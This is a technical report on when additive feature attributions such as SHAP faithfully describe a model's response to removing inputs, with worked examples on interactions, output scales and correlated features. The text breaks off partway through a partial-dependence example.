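# When Contribution Totals Stop Being Faithful: The Limits of Additive Explanations

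## What is a contribution total, and what would make it faithful?

A contribution total is the number that an explanation gives to one part of a model's input, as that part's share of a prediction. An additive explanation consists of a base value and one total for each part, with no entry for combinations of parts. People use additive explanations to make sense of machine-learning models that are too complicated to read directly. Medical researchers attach them to risk scores, and researchers at a large US bank have proposed using them to tell applicants why a model turned them down.

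Wang, Chen and Wang (2026), in *Predicting anti-CCP positivity and early rheumatoid arthritis onset from routine laboratory parameters*, trained models to estimate the probability that a patient at a rheumatology clinic will develop rheumatoid arthritis within a year, using 29 laboratory measurements. For one patient, a neural network estimated the probability at 0.002. The explanation of this estimate starts from 0.799 and adds a contribution for each measurement. High albumin contributes −0.167, a low erythrocyte sedimentation rate (ESR, a marker of inflammation) −0.135, and low C-reactive protein (CRP, also a marker of inflammation) −0.117. These three lower the total to 0.380, and the other 26 measurements together contribute the remaining −0.378.

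The totals can add up to exactly 0.002 even if the albumin figure doesn't measure the effect of changing albumin alone. Giving this patient an ordinary albumin level, with everything else unchanged, may not raise the risk by 0.167.

### Baselines and the removal game

A part is whatever the explanation gives a number to. Here it is a laboratory value; elsewhere it may be a word or a patch of an image. Asking what albumin contributes means asking what the model would do without it, but most models cannot run with a value missing, so something has to replace it. The baseline is the reference input, or the distribution of reference inputs, that replaces a part when the explanation treats it as absent. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Explaining by Removing*, found that 26 explanation methods all work by removing features, but differ in how they do it. Some put in a neutral value such as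 zero, some average over a distribution of values, and some train a separate model for every subset of features.

Wang and colleagues used a background set that a clustering algorithm condensed from patient data, so their base value of 0.799 is roughly the model's average output for people at that clinic. It is high because 407 of the 500 patients developed the disease within the year. Against a baseline of healthy adults, the base value would presumably be far lower, leaving a much smaller gap between it and the same prediction of 0.002 for albumin to account for. In *Development and multi-database validation of machine learning models for 28-day mortality prediction*, which concerns intensive-care patients with lung disease, the base value is 0.2332. Adding the totals to it gives 0.086 for one patient and 0.698 for another.

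Let N be the set of all n parts and S any subset. The removal game v(S) is the model's output when the parts in S keep their real values and the baseline replaces the rest. v(N) is the prediction, and v(∅), with everything replaced, is the base value. The game is a table with 2ⁿ rows, one for each subset, which is about 537 million rows for 29 blood tests. The name comes from cooperative game theory, where v(S) is the payoff the players in S can earn together.

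Contribution totals depend on the baseline. Sarpong and Commey (2026) illustrate this in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* with a model that multiplies two inputs, both equal to 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), a standard method gives each input a total of ½. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first input gets 0 and the second gets 1. Both answers are valid because they compare the prediction with different baselines. When the baseline is a distribution, one must also choose whether to average over all the reference patients or only over those who match this patient on the values still present. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two averages agree in general only if the features are statistically independent. Two markers of inflammation in the same blood sample are unlikely to be independent.

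*Feature Attribution from First Principles* (2025) shows that dividing up the raw output without a baseline leads to a contradiction. If a model outputs 5 for everybody, no input affects its output, so every total should be zero. Yet the totals would also have to sum to 5.

### Completeness and the Shapley value

An explanation is complete if its totals sum to the prediction minus the base value, v(N) − v(∅). Most additive methods aim for completeness, and the blood-test explanation has it.

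The phrase "additive feature attribution" comes from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP (short for SHapley Additive exPlanations). Lundberg and Lee treated an explanation as a small model in its own right:

g(z) = φ₀ + φ₁z₁ + φ₂z₂ + … + φₙzₙ

Here zᵢ is 1 if part i is present and 0 if it is absent, φ₀ is the base value, and φᵢ is the total for part i. Six existing methods share this form and differ only in how they compute the φ values.

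Written this way, an additive explanation makes a prediction for every row of the removal game, because each choice of zeros and ones corresponds to one subset S. Completeness and the right base value guarantee that g matches the model in only two of those rows, the one with every part present and the one with none. For 29 blood tests, that leaves about 537 million rows where g and the model can differ.

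Infinitely many sets of totals are complete, so a method needs some further rule for choosing among them. SHAP takes its rule from the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who proposed it in 1953 for sharing a payoff among players. Add the parts one at a time, in some order, and note how much the output changes when part i arrives. The Shapley value of i is the average of that change over all possible orders:

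φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ], summing over all S that do not contain i

The first bracket is the fraction of orders in which exactly the members of S come before i. The second is the change i makes when it joins S.

Lundberg and Lee argued that the Shapley value gives the only additive explanation with three properties: completeness, a zero for any feature missing from the input, and consistency, which means that if a model changes so that a part makes at least as much difference in every context, the part's total must not fall. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025) gives a counterexample with two parts, where v is 0 with neither part, 1 with either one alone and 3 with both. Assigning credit in one fixed order has all three properties but gives totals of 2 and 1, whereas the Shapley value gives 1½ each. The theorem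 also needs symmetry, meaning that parts with interchangeable roles get equal totals, and van Batenburg proves a repaired version. Even the repaired conditions do not require g to match the model in any row between the top and the bottom of the table.

### A game with two symptoms

A small example in Lundberg and Lee's paper shows how much this leaves open. A sickness score is 0 for someone with neither fever nor cough, 5 for someone with exactly one of them, and 2 for someone with both. The patient in the example has both.

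If fever comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 5, a change of +5. If it comes second, after cough, it lowers the score from 5 to 2, a change of −3. The average is 1. Cough gets 1 in the same way, and 1 + 1 = 2, so the explanation is complete. Lundberg and Lee asked people to divide the credit in this example and one other, and their answers were much closer to SHAP's than to the competing methods'.

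If we remove the cough, adding up what remains gives 0 + 1 = 1, but the model's actual score is 5. The direction is also wrong, since cough has a positive total but removing it raises the score.

What the totals miss has a name and a formula. The pure interaction m(S) is the part of the output that appears only when all members of S are present together. (Game theorists call it the Möbius coefficient or Harsanyi dividend.) One computes it as an alternating sum of v over the subsets of S:

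m(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T), summing over all T inside S

For fever alone this is 5 − 0 = 5, and it is the same for cough. For the pair it is v(both) − v(fever) − v(cough) + v(neither) = 2 − 5 − 5 + 0 = −8.

| Symptoms present | Score v(S) | Pure interaction m(S) | Base value plus Shapley totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| fever only | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| cough only | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| both | 2 | −8 | 2 |

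Every output can be recovered exactly from the pure interactions. For any set T, v(T) is the sum of m(S) over all subsets S of T, including the empty set. With both symptoms present, that is 0 + 5 + 5 − 8 = 2. This always works because, when the definition of m is substituted into the sum, v(T) appears once, while v(U) for each smaller subset U of T appears equally often with a plus and a minus sign and cancels. Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues (2025) note in *Exact Computation of Any-Order Shapley Interactions for Graph Neural Networks* that m is the only measure from which every value of the game can be recovered by addition in this way.

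An additive explanation has no separate term for the −8 interaction. The Shapley value gives half of it to each symptom, so a fever worth 5 by itself gets a total of 1. If the interaction were zero, the totals would be 5 and 5 and every row would match. The arthritis model probably has the same problem to some degree, since Wang and colleagues report that ESR and CRP reinforce each other in its predictions.

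Parts can be columns in a table or nodes in a graph. A graph is a set of nodes, some of them joined by edges. In medical data, a node might be one test result, with edges linking it to earlier and later results of the same test. A graph neural network computes a representation of each node from its own features and those of its neighbours, and a last stage, the readout, combines these representations into one prediction. The removal game applies directly to graphs. Muschalik and colleagues remove a node by replacing its features with their averages over all nodes in the graph.

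### Four things "faithful" can mean

Another of Wang and colleagues' patients had a raised level (2.11 on a standardised scale) of anti-CCP antibodies, the standard blood marker for rheumatoid arthritis, but the antibody's contribution total was −0.065. Wang and colleagues take this to mean that one raised marker cannot outweigh several low ones, though that would explain a small positive total better than a negative one. What can a doctor conclude from the −0.065?

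The number alone does not determine whether a contribution total is faithful. In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) rewrote eight published criteria of faithfulness in a common form. They also proved that any two of three well-known criteria can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They argue that faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and that accuracy requires a definite claim, which a list of numbers does not supply. People use contribution totals to make four different claims.

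The weakest definition of faithfulness is completeness, which requires that the totals sum to the prediction. Sarpong and Commey include it among the working definitions in the literature and say that methods built to be complete satisfy it trivially. The totals in the symptom game also satisfy it.

A stronger claim is that the totals are the terms the model itself adds up to get its output. Such a model is additive by construction. Bechler-Speicher, Zerio and colleagues (2025), in *SuperMAN*, built one that predicts Crohn's disease from graphs of blood-test results, and they read a node's total directly from this sum. They do this only for nodes whose graph the model does not mix non-linearly with other graphs.

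Even then, a term in the sum may not equal the effect of the node it is named after, because each node's term in SuperMAN also depends on the features of other nodes. Suppose two nodes have learned values of 3 and 1, and each node's term is the sum of both values, which SuperMAN's formula allows as a special case. Each term is 4, and the output is 8. Removing the first node by setting its value to zero lowers the output by 6, to 2, even though that node's contribution total was 4.

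Removal faithfulness is the claim that sums of totals predict the output when sets of parts are removed. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) gives a general version, requiring attribution scores to predict the observed effects of a stated family of interventions to within a stated tolerance. It adds that training should have prepared the model for the altered inputs. Removal faithfulness is therefore a matter of degree, and it depends on the baseline and on which sets are removed. Scores can also differ in how well they predict the size and the direction of an effect. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) applied SHAP to components extracted by a sparse autoencoder, a tool for breaking up a network's internal activity. SHAP's rankings disagreed with the measured causal effects. Once the experiment controlled for how active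 the components were, scores computed separately for each input kept their advantage in predicting direction but not in judging importance.

The last claim is that an input's total predicts how the output responds to a small change in that input. Sarpong and Commey give an example where the total matches the effect of removing an input but not the effect of changing it slightly. The model is f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with x = 1 and a baseline of 0. Its one input has a total of 0.993, and removing that input lowers the output by exactly that amount. But the curve is nearly flat at x = 1, with a slope of about 0.034, so reducing x by 1 percent lowers the output by only about 0.0003. A proportional share of the total would be 0.01.

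This report is about the gap between completeness and removal faithfulness. Additivity by construction matters because it seems like the surest way to close that gap. The response to small changes is a separate question, and gradients measure it better. We hold totals to the removal standard because people will read them as the effects of removal, since a total has a sign and is in the units of the output.

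That reading matters in credit decisions. US lenders must give a rejected applicant the principal reasons for the decision, partly so that the applicant can see where the application fell short and improve it. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure from researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, which compares the applicant with an approved reference profile and picks the factors with the largest Shapley totals as the reasons. If two of those factors interacted as fever and cough do, the notice would list both if it had room, and an applicant who fixed only one would end up with a worse score than before.

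## When does adding up contributions describe a model exactly?

A rejected applicant could safely fix one factor at a time if the factors in the bank's model did not interact. More generally, one total per part reproduces every row of the removal game if and only if the parts do not interact, meaning that m(S) = 0 for every set S of two or more parts.

### The condition and its proof

Suppose that all these interactions are zero. The sum that recovers v(T) from the pure interactions then has terms only for the empty set and the single parts:

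v(T) = m(∅) + Σ m({i}), summing over all i in T

This is an additive explanation with base value m(∅) = v(∅) and a total of m({i}) = v({i}) − v(∅) for each part i. It matches the model for every T.

Conversely, suppose that some base value φ₀ and some totals φᵢ match the model in every row. The row with nothing present gives φ₀ = v(∅), and each row with a single part gives φᵢ = v({i}) − v(∅) = m({i}). For a pair of parts, the formula for m gives

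m({i, j}) = (φ₀ + φᵢ + φⱼ) − (φ₀ + φᵢ) − (φ₀ + φⱼ) + φ₀ = 0

With three parts present, the output is φ₀ plus the three parts' totals. It is also the sum of m over all subsets of the three. In that sum, the empty set and the single parts add up to φ₀ plus the three totals, and the pairs add nothing, so the interaction of all three must be zero. The same argument then applies to sets of four, five and so on.

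The proof shows that at most one set of totals can match every row, and each total in it is the effect of adding that part alone to the baseline. When such totals exist, they equal the Shapley values, because each part changes the output by the same amount no matter when it is added, so averaging over orders gives that same amount. Game theorists call a game with such totals inessential.

Each input has its own removal game, so the condition can hold for one patient and fail for another. In *Shapley Residuals*, Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021) discuss the model x₁ + 2x₂x₃, with independent features that average zero. At the input (1, 1, 1), x₂ and x₃ contribute nothing separately and 2 together, so the 2 is entirely interaction. The Shapley totals are 1, 1 and 1. The model x₁ + x₂ + x₃ has the same totals at that input but no interactions, so you can't tell from the totals whether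 the condition holds. At (1, 0, 1), the product contributes nothing whichever features are removed, so the totals of 1, 0 and 0 are exact even though the model is not additive.

### Sums of one-feature functions

For the condition to hold at every input, the model itself must have a particular form. A generalized additive model (GAM) computes its output as a constant plus one function per feature:

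f(x) = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

A generalized additive model (GAM) is additive by construction, and each of its terms depends on a single feature. This avoids the problem with SuperMAN, where a node's term also depends on other nodes. Each term in a GAM can be any curve, which people can plot and check. Di Cecco (2026), in *The Quadrilateral Loss*, recalls a GAM of pneumonia patients in which asthma lowered the predicted risk of death because of how hospitals triaged those patients.

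Suppose the baseline replaces absent features without regard to the values of the present ones. When feature i arrives, its term changes from its baseline average to fᵢ(xᵢ), and every other term stays as it was. The output therefore changes by

fᵢ(xᵢ) − E[fᵢ(Xᵢ)]

whatever else is present, where E is the average over the baseline. No interactions arise, and the Shapley value of feature i is its own term minus that term's average. Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, proved this recovery result as the simplest case of a theorem that also covers models with interaction terms. It holds however strongly the features depend on one another in the data. They also tried it on a GAM that predicts from census data whether a Californian commutes for more than 20 minutes. For the feature they plotted, SHAP values from the standard approximate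 algorithm lay almost exactly on the model's own curve.

Conversely, if the removal game is additive at every input, the total for feature i is always v({i}) − v(∅), which depends only on xᵢ. The base value and the totals add up to f(x), so f is a sum of one-feature functions.

SHAP values can be used to test whether a model is additive. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) point out in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* that if every SHAP value depends only on its own feature, the model is additive. A plot of SHAP values against the feature then forms a single curve that shows how the prediction changes with that feature. Without additivity, the plot can mislead. In a heart-disease model, Günther and colleagues found a patient whose 50 nearest neighbours had SHAP values for age that rose with age, but whose own predicted risk fell when the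 researchers raised the patient's age and kept everything else fixed.

They also prove an approximate version. Suppose that, in a region of similar patients, each feature's SHAP values have a variance of at most ε among patients with the same value of that feature. Then some additive model matches f in that region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε, where d is the number of features. The guarantee is weak when there are many features. With the 29 blood tests of the arthritis model, d² is 841. To guarantee a typical error below 0.1 in the predicted probability, each test's SHAP values could have a standard deviation of only about 0.003 among patients with the same result.

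Di Cecco tests the model directly, without computing any totals. Take two inputs, x and y, and swap one feature between them to get x′ and y′. The model is additive if and only if

f(x) − f(x′) − f(y′) + f(y) = 0

for every pair of inputs and every feature, provided that all combinations of feature values are allowed. In an additive model each term appears once with a plus and once with a minus. For the converse, fix y as a reference point and replace the features of x by those of y one at a time. If the difference is always zero, each replacement changes the output by an amount that depends only on the feature replaced, so the output is a sum of such amounts.

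Di Cecco then trained a small network to predict Californian house prices from eight features, with a penalty on the square of this difference. A light penalty removed 91 percent of the measured interaction and raised the mean squared error by only 0.008. Removing nearly all of it raised the error from 0.370 to 0.470. For comparison, the prices have a variance of 1.31. Most of what the network had learned about combinations of features therefore did little to improve its predictions, but the rest made them noticeably more accurate. The test covers only pairs drawn from the data, so the network could still have interactions elsewhere.

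### Logits and probabilities

A model can be additive on one output scale and not on another. Most classifiers compute a logit, log(p / (1 − p)), and convert it to the probability p at the end. If the base logit is −4 and two features each add 2, the first feature added raises the probability from about 0.02 to 0.12, and the second raises it from 0.12 to 0.50.

| Features present | Logit | Probability | Base value plus Shapley totals, in probability |
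|---|---|---|---|
| neither | −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| either one | −2 | 0.119 | 0.259 |
| both | 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

The logits add exactly, but the probabilities have a pure interaction of 0.500 − 0.119 − 0.119 + 0.018 = 0.280, more than half of the final prediction. Each feature gets a Shapley total of 0.241, but removing either one lowers the probability by 0.381. The curve that converts logits to probabilities is flat near 0 and steep near 0.5, so adding the same 2 units of logit raises the probability more when the other feature is already present. The arthritis explanation adds up probabilities, so it would almost certainly involve interactions even if the network's logits were perfectly additive.

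Changing the scale can also change which feature looks most important. The SHAP documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* uses a made-up model that adds 1 to the logit if feature A is positive and 100 if feature B exceeds 1.5, which it rarely does. When both features are zero, A's contribution is −0.506 and B's is −6.0 in logits. In probabilities, A's is −0.113 and B's is only −0.027, because a jump of 100 in the logit can't raise a probability above 1. The page recommends logits for adding and subtracting, and probabilities for people who care about changes in probability.

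Even the sign of a feature's total can differ between log-odds (another name for the logit) and probability. Kumar and Chandran (2021), in *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, derived the Shapley values of a logistic regression with two independent, normally distributed features. In log-odds, each total depends only on its own feature. In probability, it also depends on the other feature and on how widely both features vary. If the average log-odds are positive and both features are at their averages, both totals are zero in log-odds and positive in probability. This is because knowing that a feature is at its average leaves the expected log-odds unchanged but reduces their spread, which raises the expected probability when the average log-odds are positive.

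If the baseline is a distribution, it also matters whether one averages before or after taking the logit. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) gives an example in which the log-odds are 0 or 4 with equal chance, so their average is 2. The corresponding probabilities, 0.5 and 0.982, average 0.741, which converts to log-odds of about 1.05. A model with additive logits stays additive if one averages the logits, but generally does not if one averages the probabilities and converts the result back to log-odds.

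Statisticians call an interaction removable if some change of scale makes the effects add. The interaction between fever and cough is not removable, because fever raises the score without a cough and lowers it with one, and any rescaling that preserves the order of the scores keeps this reversal. *Interpretation of interaction* (2007) states more generally that removable interactions are incompatible with such reversals. It also warns that a scale chosen to remove an interaction may have no useful meaning. Log-odds have a useful meaning, but a patient who wants a probability must still convert them.

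### Correlated features

The recovery result assumed that the baseline replaces absent features independently of the present ones. It can fail under conditioning, which averages only over cases that match the present values. Kumar and colleagues illustrate the effect of conditioning with the additive model x₁ + 3x₂ at the input (1, 1). Both features are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1, and their correlation is *a*.

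| | Independent replacement | Conditioning on present features |
|---|---|---|
| v(neither) | 0 | 0 |
| v(x₁ only) | 1 | 1 + 3a |
| v(x₂ only) | 3 | 3 + a |
| v(both) | 4 | 4 |
| Pure interaction | 0 | −4a |
| Shapley totals | 1 and 3 | 1 + a and 3 − a |

Given x₁ = 1, the expected value of x₂ is a. The model multiplies x₂ by 3, so x₁ contributes 1 + 3a when it comes first. When x₁ comes second, it adds only 4 − (3 + a) = 1 − a, because x₂ has already provided some of the same information. The average is 1 + a. The interaction of −4a measures this overlap in the data, since the model's formula has no interaction term.

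As the correlation a approaches 1, both totals approach 2, although the model gives x₂ three times the weight of x₁. Even a feature that the model ignores can get credit. If the model is just x₁, the general formula in Kumar and colleagues' paper gives x₂ a total of ax₂/2. Bordt and von Luxburg use the model x₁ + x₂ to show that recovery under conditioning requires independence, because each feature's total otherwise depends on the other feature's value too.

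Researchers disagree about which game to use. Independent replacement can produce combinations that never occur, such as one inflammation marker at its highest level and a closely related one at its lowest, and a complicated model may give erratic predictions for them. Conditioning avoids such combinations but requires estimating the distribution of the absent features given each subset of present ones. *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* (2026) reports that recent releases of widely used SHAP software default to independent replacement, and calls the choice unsettled.

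Whether to use conditioning or independent replacement depends on the question. Conditioning suits a doctor who wants to know what a test result reveals about the likely prediction before the other results arrive. Removal faithfulness concerns what the model does when someone replaces an input, so independent replacement suits it better. The objection about impossible combinations is also weaker for an additive model, because each of its functions receives only one feature, and each value can be ordinary even when the combination is not.

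### Many ways to write the same model

A GAM's terms are not unique. Adding 5 to f₁ and subtracting 5 from f₂ leaves every prediction unchanged, and the node terms in a graph model that sums them can be shifted in the same way. Subtracting each term's average removes this ambiguity. The removal game also removes it automatically, because each total measures the distance from the baseline.

Models with interactions have a more serious ambiguity, which Lengerich, Tan and colleagues (2019) describe in *Purifying Interaction Effects with the Functional ANOVA*. One of their examples comes down to this identity:

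x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ = (x₁ + 1)(x₂ + 1) − 1

The left side appears to have two separate effects and an interaction, and the right side only an interaction, but both sides give the same output for every input.

The functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance) is a convention that picks one version. If the features are independent, its constant is the model's average output. The term for one feature is the average output given that feature, minus the constant. The term for a pair is

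E[f | xᵢ, xⱼ] − E[f | xᵢ] − E[f | xⱼ] + E[f]

which is the formula for m({i, j}) with average outputs as the values of v. At any given input, the functional ANOVA terms are therefore the pure interactions of the removal game. Lengerich and colleagues compute them for tree-based models by repeatedly moving averages out of the interaction terms and into the simpler ones, without changing any prediction. In several models trained on real data, the effects before and after this procedure contradicted each other.

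When features are dependent, the convention needs a stricter rule that each term be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own features. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*, describe the terms explicitly for continuous features in a bounded range, where every combination of values has some chance of occurring. The decomposition is then unique. For x₁ + 3x₂ with centred features, it gives x₁ and 3x₂ with no interaction, whatever the correlation, because those terms already satisfy the rule. A decomposition can therefore take dependence into account without giving an additive model an interaction it doesn't have. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) does the same for categorical features, and ordinary SHAP values are the special case where the features are independent.

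Centring cannot help when features nearly duplicate each other. If x₁ and x₂ are almost equal throughout the data, then x₁ + 3x₂, 4x₁ and 100x₁ − 96x₂ make almost the same predictions there. At (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, the totals for x₁ and x₂ are 1 and 3 in the first model, 4 and 0 in the second, and 100 and −96 in the third. Each pair correctly describes its own model, and the models differ when one feature changes without the other, but we can't distinguish them using this data.

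Statisticians call this concurvity, which *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) defines as occurring when functions of the other features can approximate a function of one feature. *Controlling for Omitted Variable Bias in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proves that if the match is exact, infinitely many pairs of terms describe the same expected outcome. In *Curve Your Enthusiasm*, Siems, Ripken and colleagues (2023) reduce the problem by penalising correlations between the terms during training, and report little loss of accuracy. The penalty makes large cancelling terms like 100 and −96 less likely, but it doesn't establish which of two nearly identical blood markers matters for the disease.

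### A checklist

Contribution totals predict the effect of every removal exactly if:

- the model's output is a constant plus functions of one feature each;
- the totals and the removals use the output scale on which this is true, and any averaging takes place on that scale;
- the baseline replaces absent features independently of the present ones, or the features are statistically independent;
- each total measures its feature's term from the same baseline that the removals use.

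## What happens to the totals when features interact?

Few models meet every condition on that list. When a model does not, a complete explanation must still divide its interactions among the individual features, because it has to account for the whole prediction with one number per feature. The Shapley value divides each interaction equally among the features involved.

### Equal shares

To see why, add the parts one at a time in a random order and follow a single set T. Its pure interaction m(T) appears only when all members of T are present, so it enters the output when the last member arrives, and that member gets all the credit. Each member is equally likely to be last. On average, then, each gets m(T) divided by the number of members. Summing over the sets that contain part i gives

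φᵢ = Σ m(T) / |T|, summing over all T that contain i

*Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined* (2026) credits this formula to the game theorist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1963. In the symptom game, fever gets its own 5 plus half of −8, for a total of 1.

The effect of removing a part has a similar formula. Taking part i out of the full input destroys every interaction that i belongs to, because an interaction needs all its members. The output therefore falls by

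v(N) − v(N without i) = Σ m(T), summing over all T that contain i

The removal effect has the same terms as the Shapley value, but each counts in full. A total includes only half of each pairwise interaction and a third of each three-way interaction, so it differs from the removal effect unless the missing fractions cancel. Adding i alone to the baseline changes the output by m({i}), which includes no interactions. *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory* (2024) calls the effect of adding a feature alone its pure effect, the effect with shares of interactions its partial effect, and the effect with whole interactions its full effect. The three effects are equal when no features interact.

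Splitting the extra equally between features is a convention, and other rules exist. Suppose one feature is worth 1 alone, another is worth 3 alone, and together they produce an extra 2. The Shapley totals are 2 and 4. The proportional Shapley value, which *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) describes, divides the extra in proportion to what each feature is worth alone, giving 1.5 and 4.5. Both pairs of totals are complete because they add up to the output, 6. But removing the first feature lowers the output by 3, and removing the second lowers it by 5. These effects add up to 8, so no complete pair of totals can match both.

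The Banzhaf value does not satisfy completeness. It averages the change a part makes over all subsets of the other parts, weighting each subset equally, so each member of T gets m(T)/2^(|T|−1). In a pair, each member gets half of m(T), as before. In a set of three, each gets a quarter, and the remaining quarter is not assigned to any part.

Whatever the rule, n totals cannot record all 2ⁿ rows of the removal game, so many different games must share the same totals.

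### Same totals, different models

The two models from Kumar and colleagues, x₁ + x₂ + x₃ and x₁ + 2x₂x₃, are a small case of this. Every total is 1 in both at the input (1, 1, 1), but the outputs differ once features are removed:

| Features removed | Output of x₁ + x₂ + x₃ | Output of x₁ + 2x₂x₃ | Sum of the remaining totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| x₁ | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| x₂ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
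| x₃ | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| x₁ and x₂ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| x₂ and x₃ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Removing x₂ from the second model lowers the output by 2, twice x₂'s total, because the product averages zero without x₂. Removing x₃ afterwards does not change the output. The totals are accurate for x₁, which does not interact with other features, and for x₂ and x₃ as a group, because the whole interaction is within that group.

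The totals can also be insensitive to the feature values. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues considered a model that multiplies d independent features, each averaging zero, in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020). The expected output is zero unless all d features are present, so the entire prediction is one interaction and each feature gets an equal share, f(x)/d, whatever its own value. If the inputs are 100, 0.1 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets ⅓, and removing any one of them lowers the expected output by 1.

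### Effects that cancel

An interaction can also cancel a feature's own effect and leave a total of zero. Kumar and colleagues illustrate this with an invented admissions model that uses only gender and department:

f(g, d) = g + d − 2gd

Here g is −1 for a man and 1 for a woman, d is −1 or 1 for the two departments, and the model admits anyone with a score above zero. A woman who applies to the department with d = 1 scores 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, so the model rejects her. A man who applies to the same department scores −1 + 1 + 2 = 2, so the model admits him.

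Both features average zero, so the base value is 0. The expected score is 1 given only the woman's gender and 1 given only her department. Given both, it is 0, so the pure interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. Each feature gets half of the interaction, which brings its total to 1 − 1 = 0. The explanation of her rejection is therefore a base value of 0, 0 for gender and 0 for department. It is complete, and an auditor looking for discrimination would find nothing in it, even though changing only her gender would reverse the decision. A feature can therefore affect the output and still have a Shapley value of zero, the same value given to features that never affect it.

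The same thing happens in trained models. Kumar and colleagues trained a small decision tree to predict whether an office is occupied from the light level and the hour of the day. For one group of readings, with a light level around 320 and an hour of 10, the tree gives these probabilities:

| Features present | Probability of occupancy |
|---|---|
| neither | 0.24 |
| hour only | 0.25 |
| light only | 0.40 |
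| both | 0.01 |

Light raises the probability by 0.16 when it comes first and lowers it by 0.24 when it comes second. Its total is the average, −0.04, which makes light look negligible even though removing it from the full input would raise the probability from 0.01 to 0.25.

### Redundant features

So far the totals have understated the effect of removal, but they overstate it when features can substitute for each other. We can compare a model that outputs 1 if either of two features is active (an OR) with one that outputs 1 only if both are (an AND). Both features are active in the input and inactive in the baseline.

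| | OR | AND |
|---|---|---|
| Output with neither feature | 0 | 0 |
| Output with one feature | 1 | 0 |
| Output with both features | 1 | 1 |
| Pure interaction | −1 | 1 |
| Shapley totals | ½ and ½ | ½ and ½ |
| Fall in output when one is removed | 0 | 1 |

A doctor who sees a total of ½ for each of two blood markers might expect treating one of them to help. Treating one would turn the alarm off in the AND model, where both markers are needed to set it off, but not in the OR model, where either is enough.

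Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues take a more realistic case from the philosopher Peter Lipton. A species of beetle grows unusually long wings at certain temperatures if it has either of two mutations. For a beetle with both mutations, Lipton argued, people prefer to cite the temperature as the explanation, because the long wings required that temperature but either mutation would have been enough. If long wings score 1 and normal wings 0, the Shapley value gives ⅔ to the temperature and ⅙ to each mutation. This ranking is sensible, but the values don't match the effects of removing each factor alone, which are 1 for the temperature and 0 for each mutation.

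A removal effect of zero can have different causes. *How do features act in an individual prediction?* (Oh, 2026) compares two cases in which each feature is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 and counts as active above 0.5. In an OR model with both features active, removing the first changes nothing because the second is already enough. In an AND model with the first active and the second inactive, removing the first changes nothing because the second blocks it. In both cases the first feature's total is 0.125 and the interaction is −0.25, so someone who knew both numbers still could not tell substitution from blocking without looking at the second feature.

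### Each method shares in its own way

Break Down is an additive method that adds features in one chosen order and records the change in the prediction at each step. In *Do Not Trust Additive Explanations*, Gosiewska and Biecek (2020) applied it to a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) trained on data about Titanic passengers. For a 2-year-old boy travelling in second class, the predicted probability of survival was 0.964.

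| Method | Age | Sex | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break Down, in the order sex, class, age | 0.81 | −0.19 | −0.07 |
| Break Down, in the order sex, age, class | 0.27 | −0.19 | 0.48 |
| SHAP | 0.41 | −0.09 | 0.24 |
| LIME | −0.16 | 0.41 | −0.03 |

Second class lowers the boy's chances if it is added before age and raises them by 48 percentage points if it is added after. Gosiewska and Biecek explain that most second-class passengers were adults, so the class alone was no advantage, but most children travelled in third class, so a child in second class was better off. Once sex is included, age and class together add about 0.75 in either order, and the order only determines which of them is credited with the interaction effect. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions for similar inputs, reverses the signs of all three features. Its figures are relative weights and do not sum to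 the prediction.

The Shapley value averages a feature's contribution over every order, so SHAP doesn't require choosing one, but the average hides how much the contribution varies between orders. To show this variation, Gosiewska and Biecek compute Break Down for many random orders and draw the range as an error bar around each contribution. If nothing interacts, the bar has no width. For fever in the symptom game, it would run from −3 to 5. This warning of interactions takes little extra computation, because a Shapley calculation by sampling already computes the changes it uses.

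The methods also differ when the goal is to describe a whole model with one curve per feature. Tan, Hooker and colleagues (2023), in *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models*, compared four ways to draw the curves:

- Partial dependence sets the feature to a given value in every row of the data and averages the predictions.
- The Shapley version averages the feature's Shapley values over all rows that share the same value.
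- The gradient version multiplies the slope of the output by the feature's value and averages that.
- Distillation trains a GAM to reproduce the model's predictions as closely as it can.

All four differ even for a simple product. Let f = x₁x₂, where both features are normally distributed with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation 0.5. The model outputs 2 for the input (2, 1), and its average output is 0.5.

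To compute partial dependence at x₁ = 2, we set x₁ to 2 everywhere and average the outputs, 2x₂, which gives zero. The average is also zero at every other value of x₁ and at every value of x₂, so both curves are flat and both features get 0.

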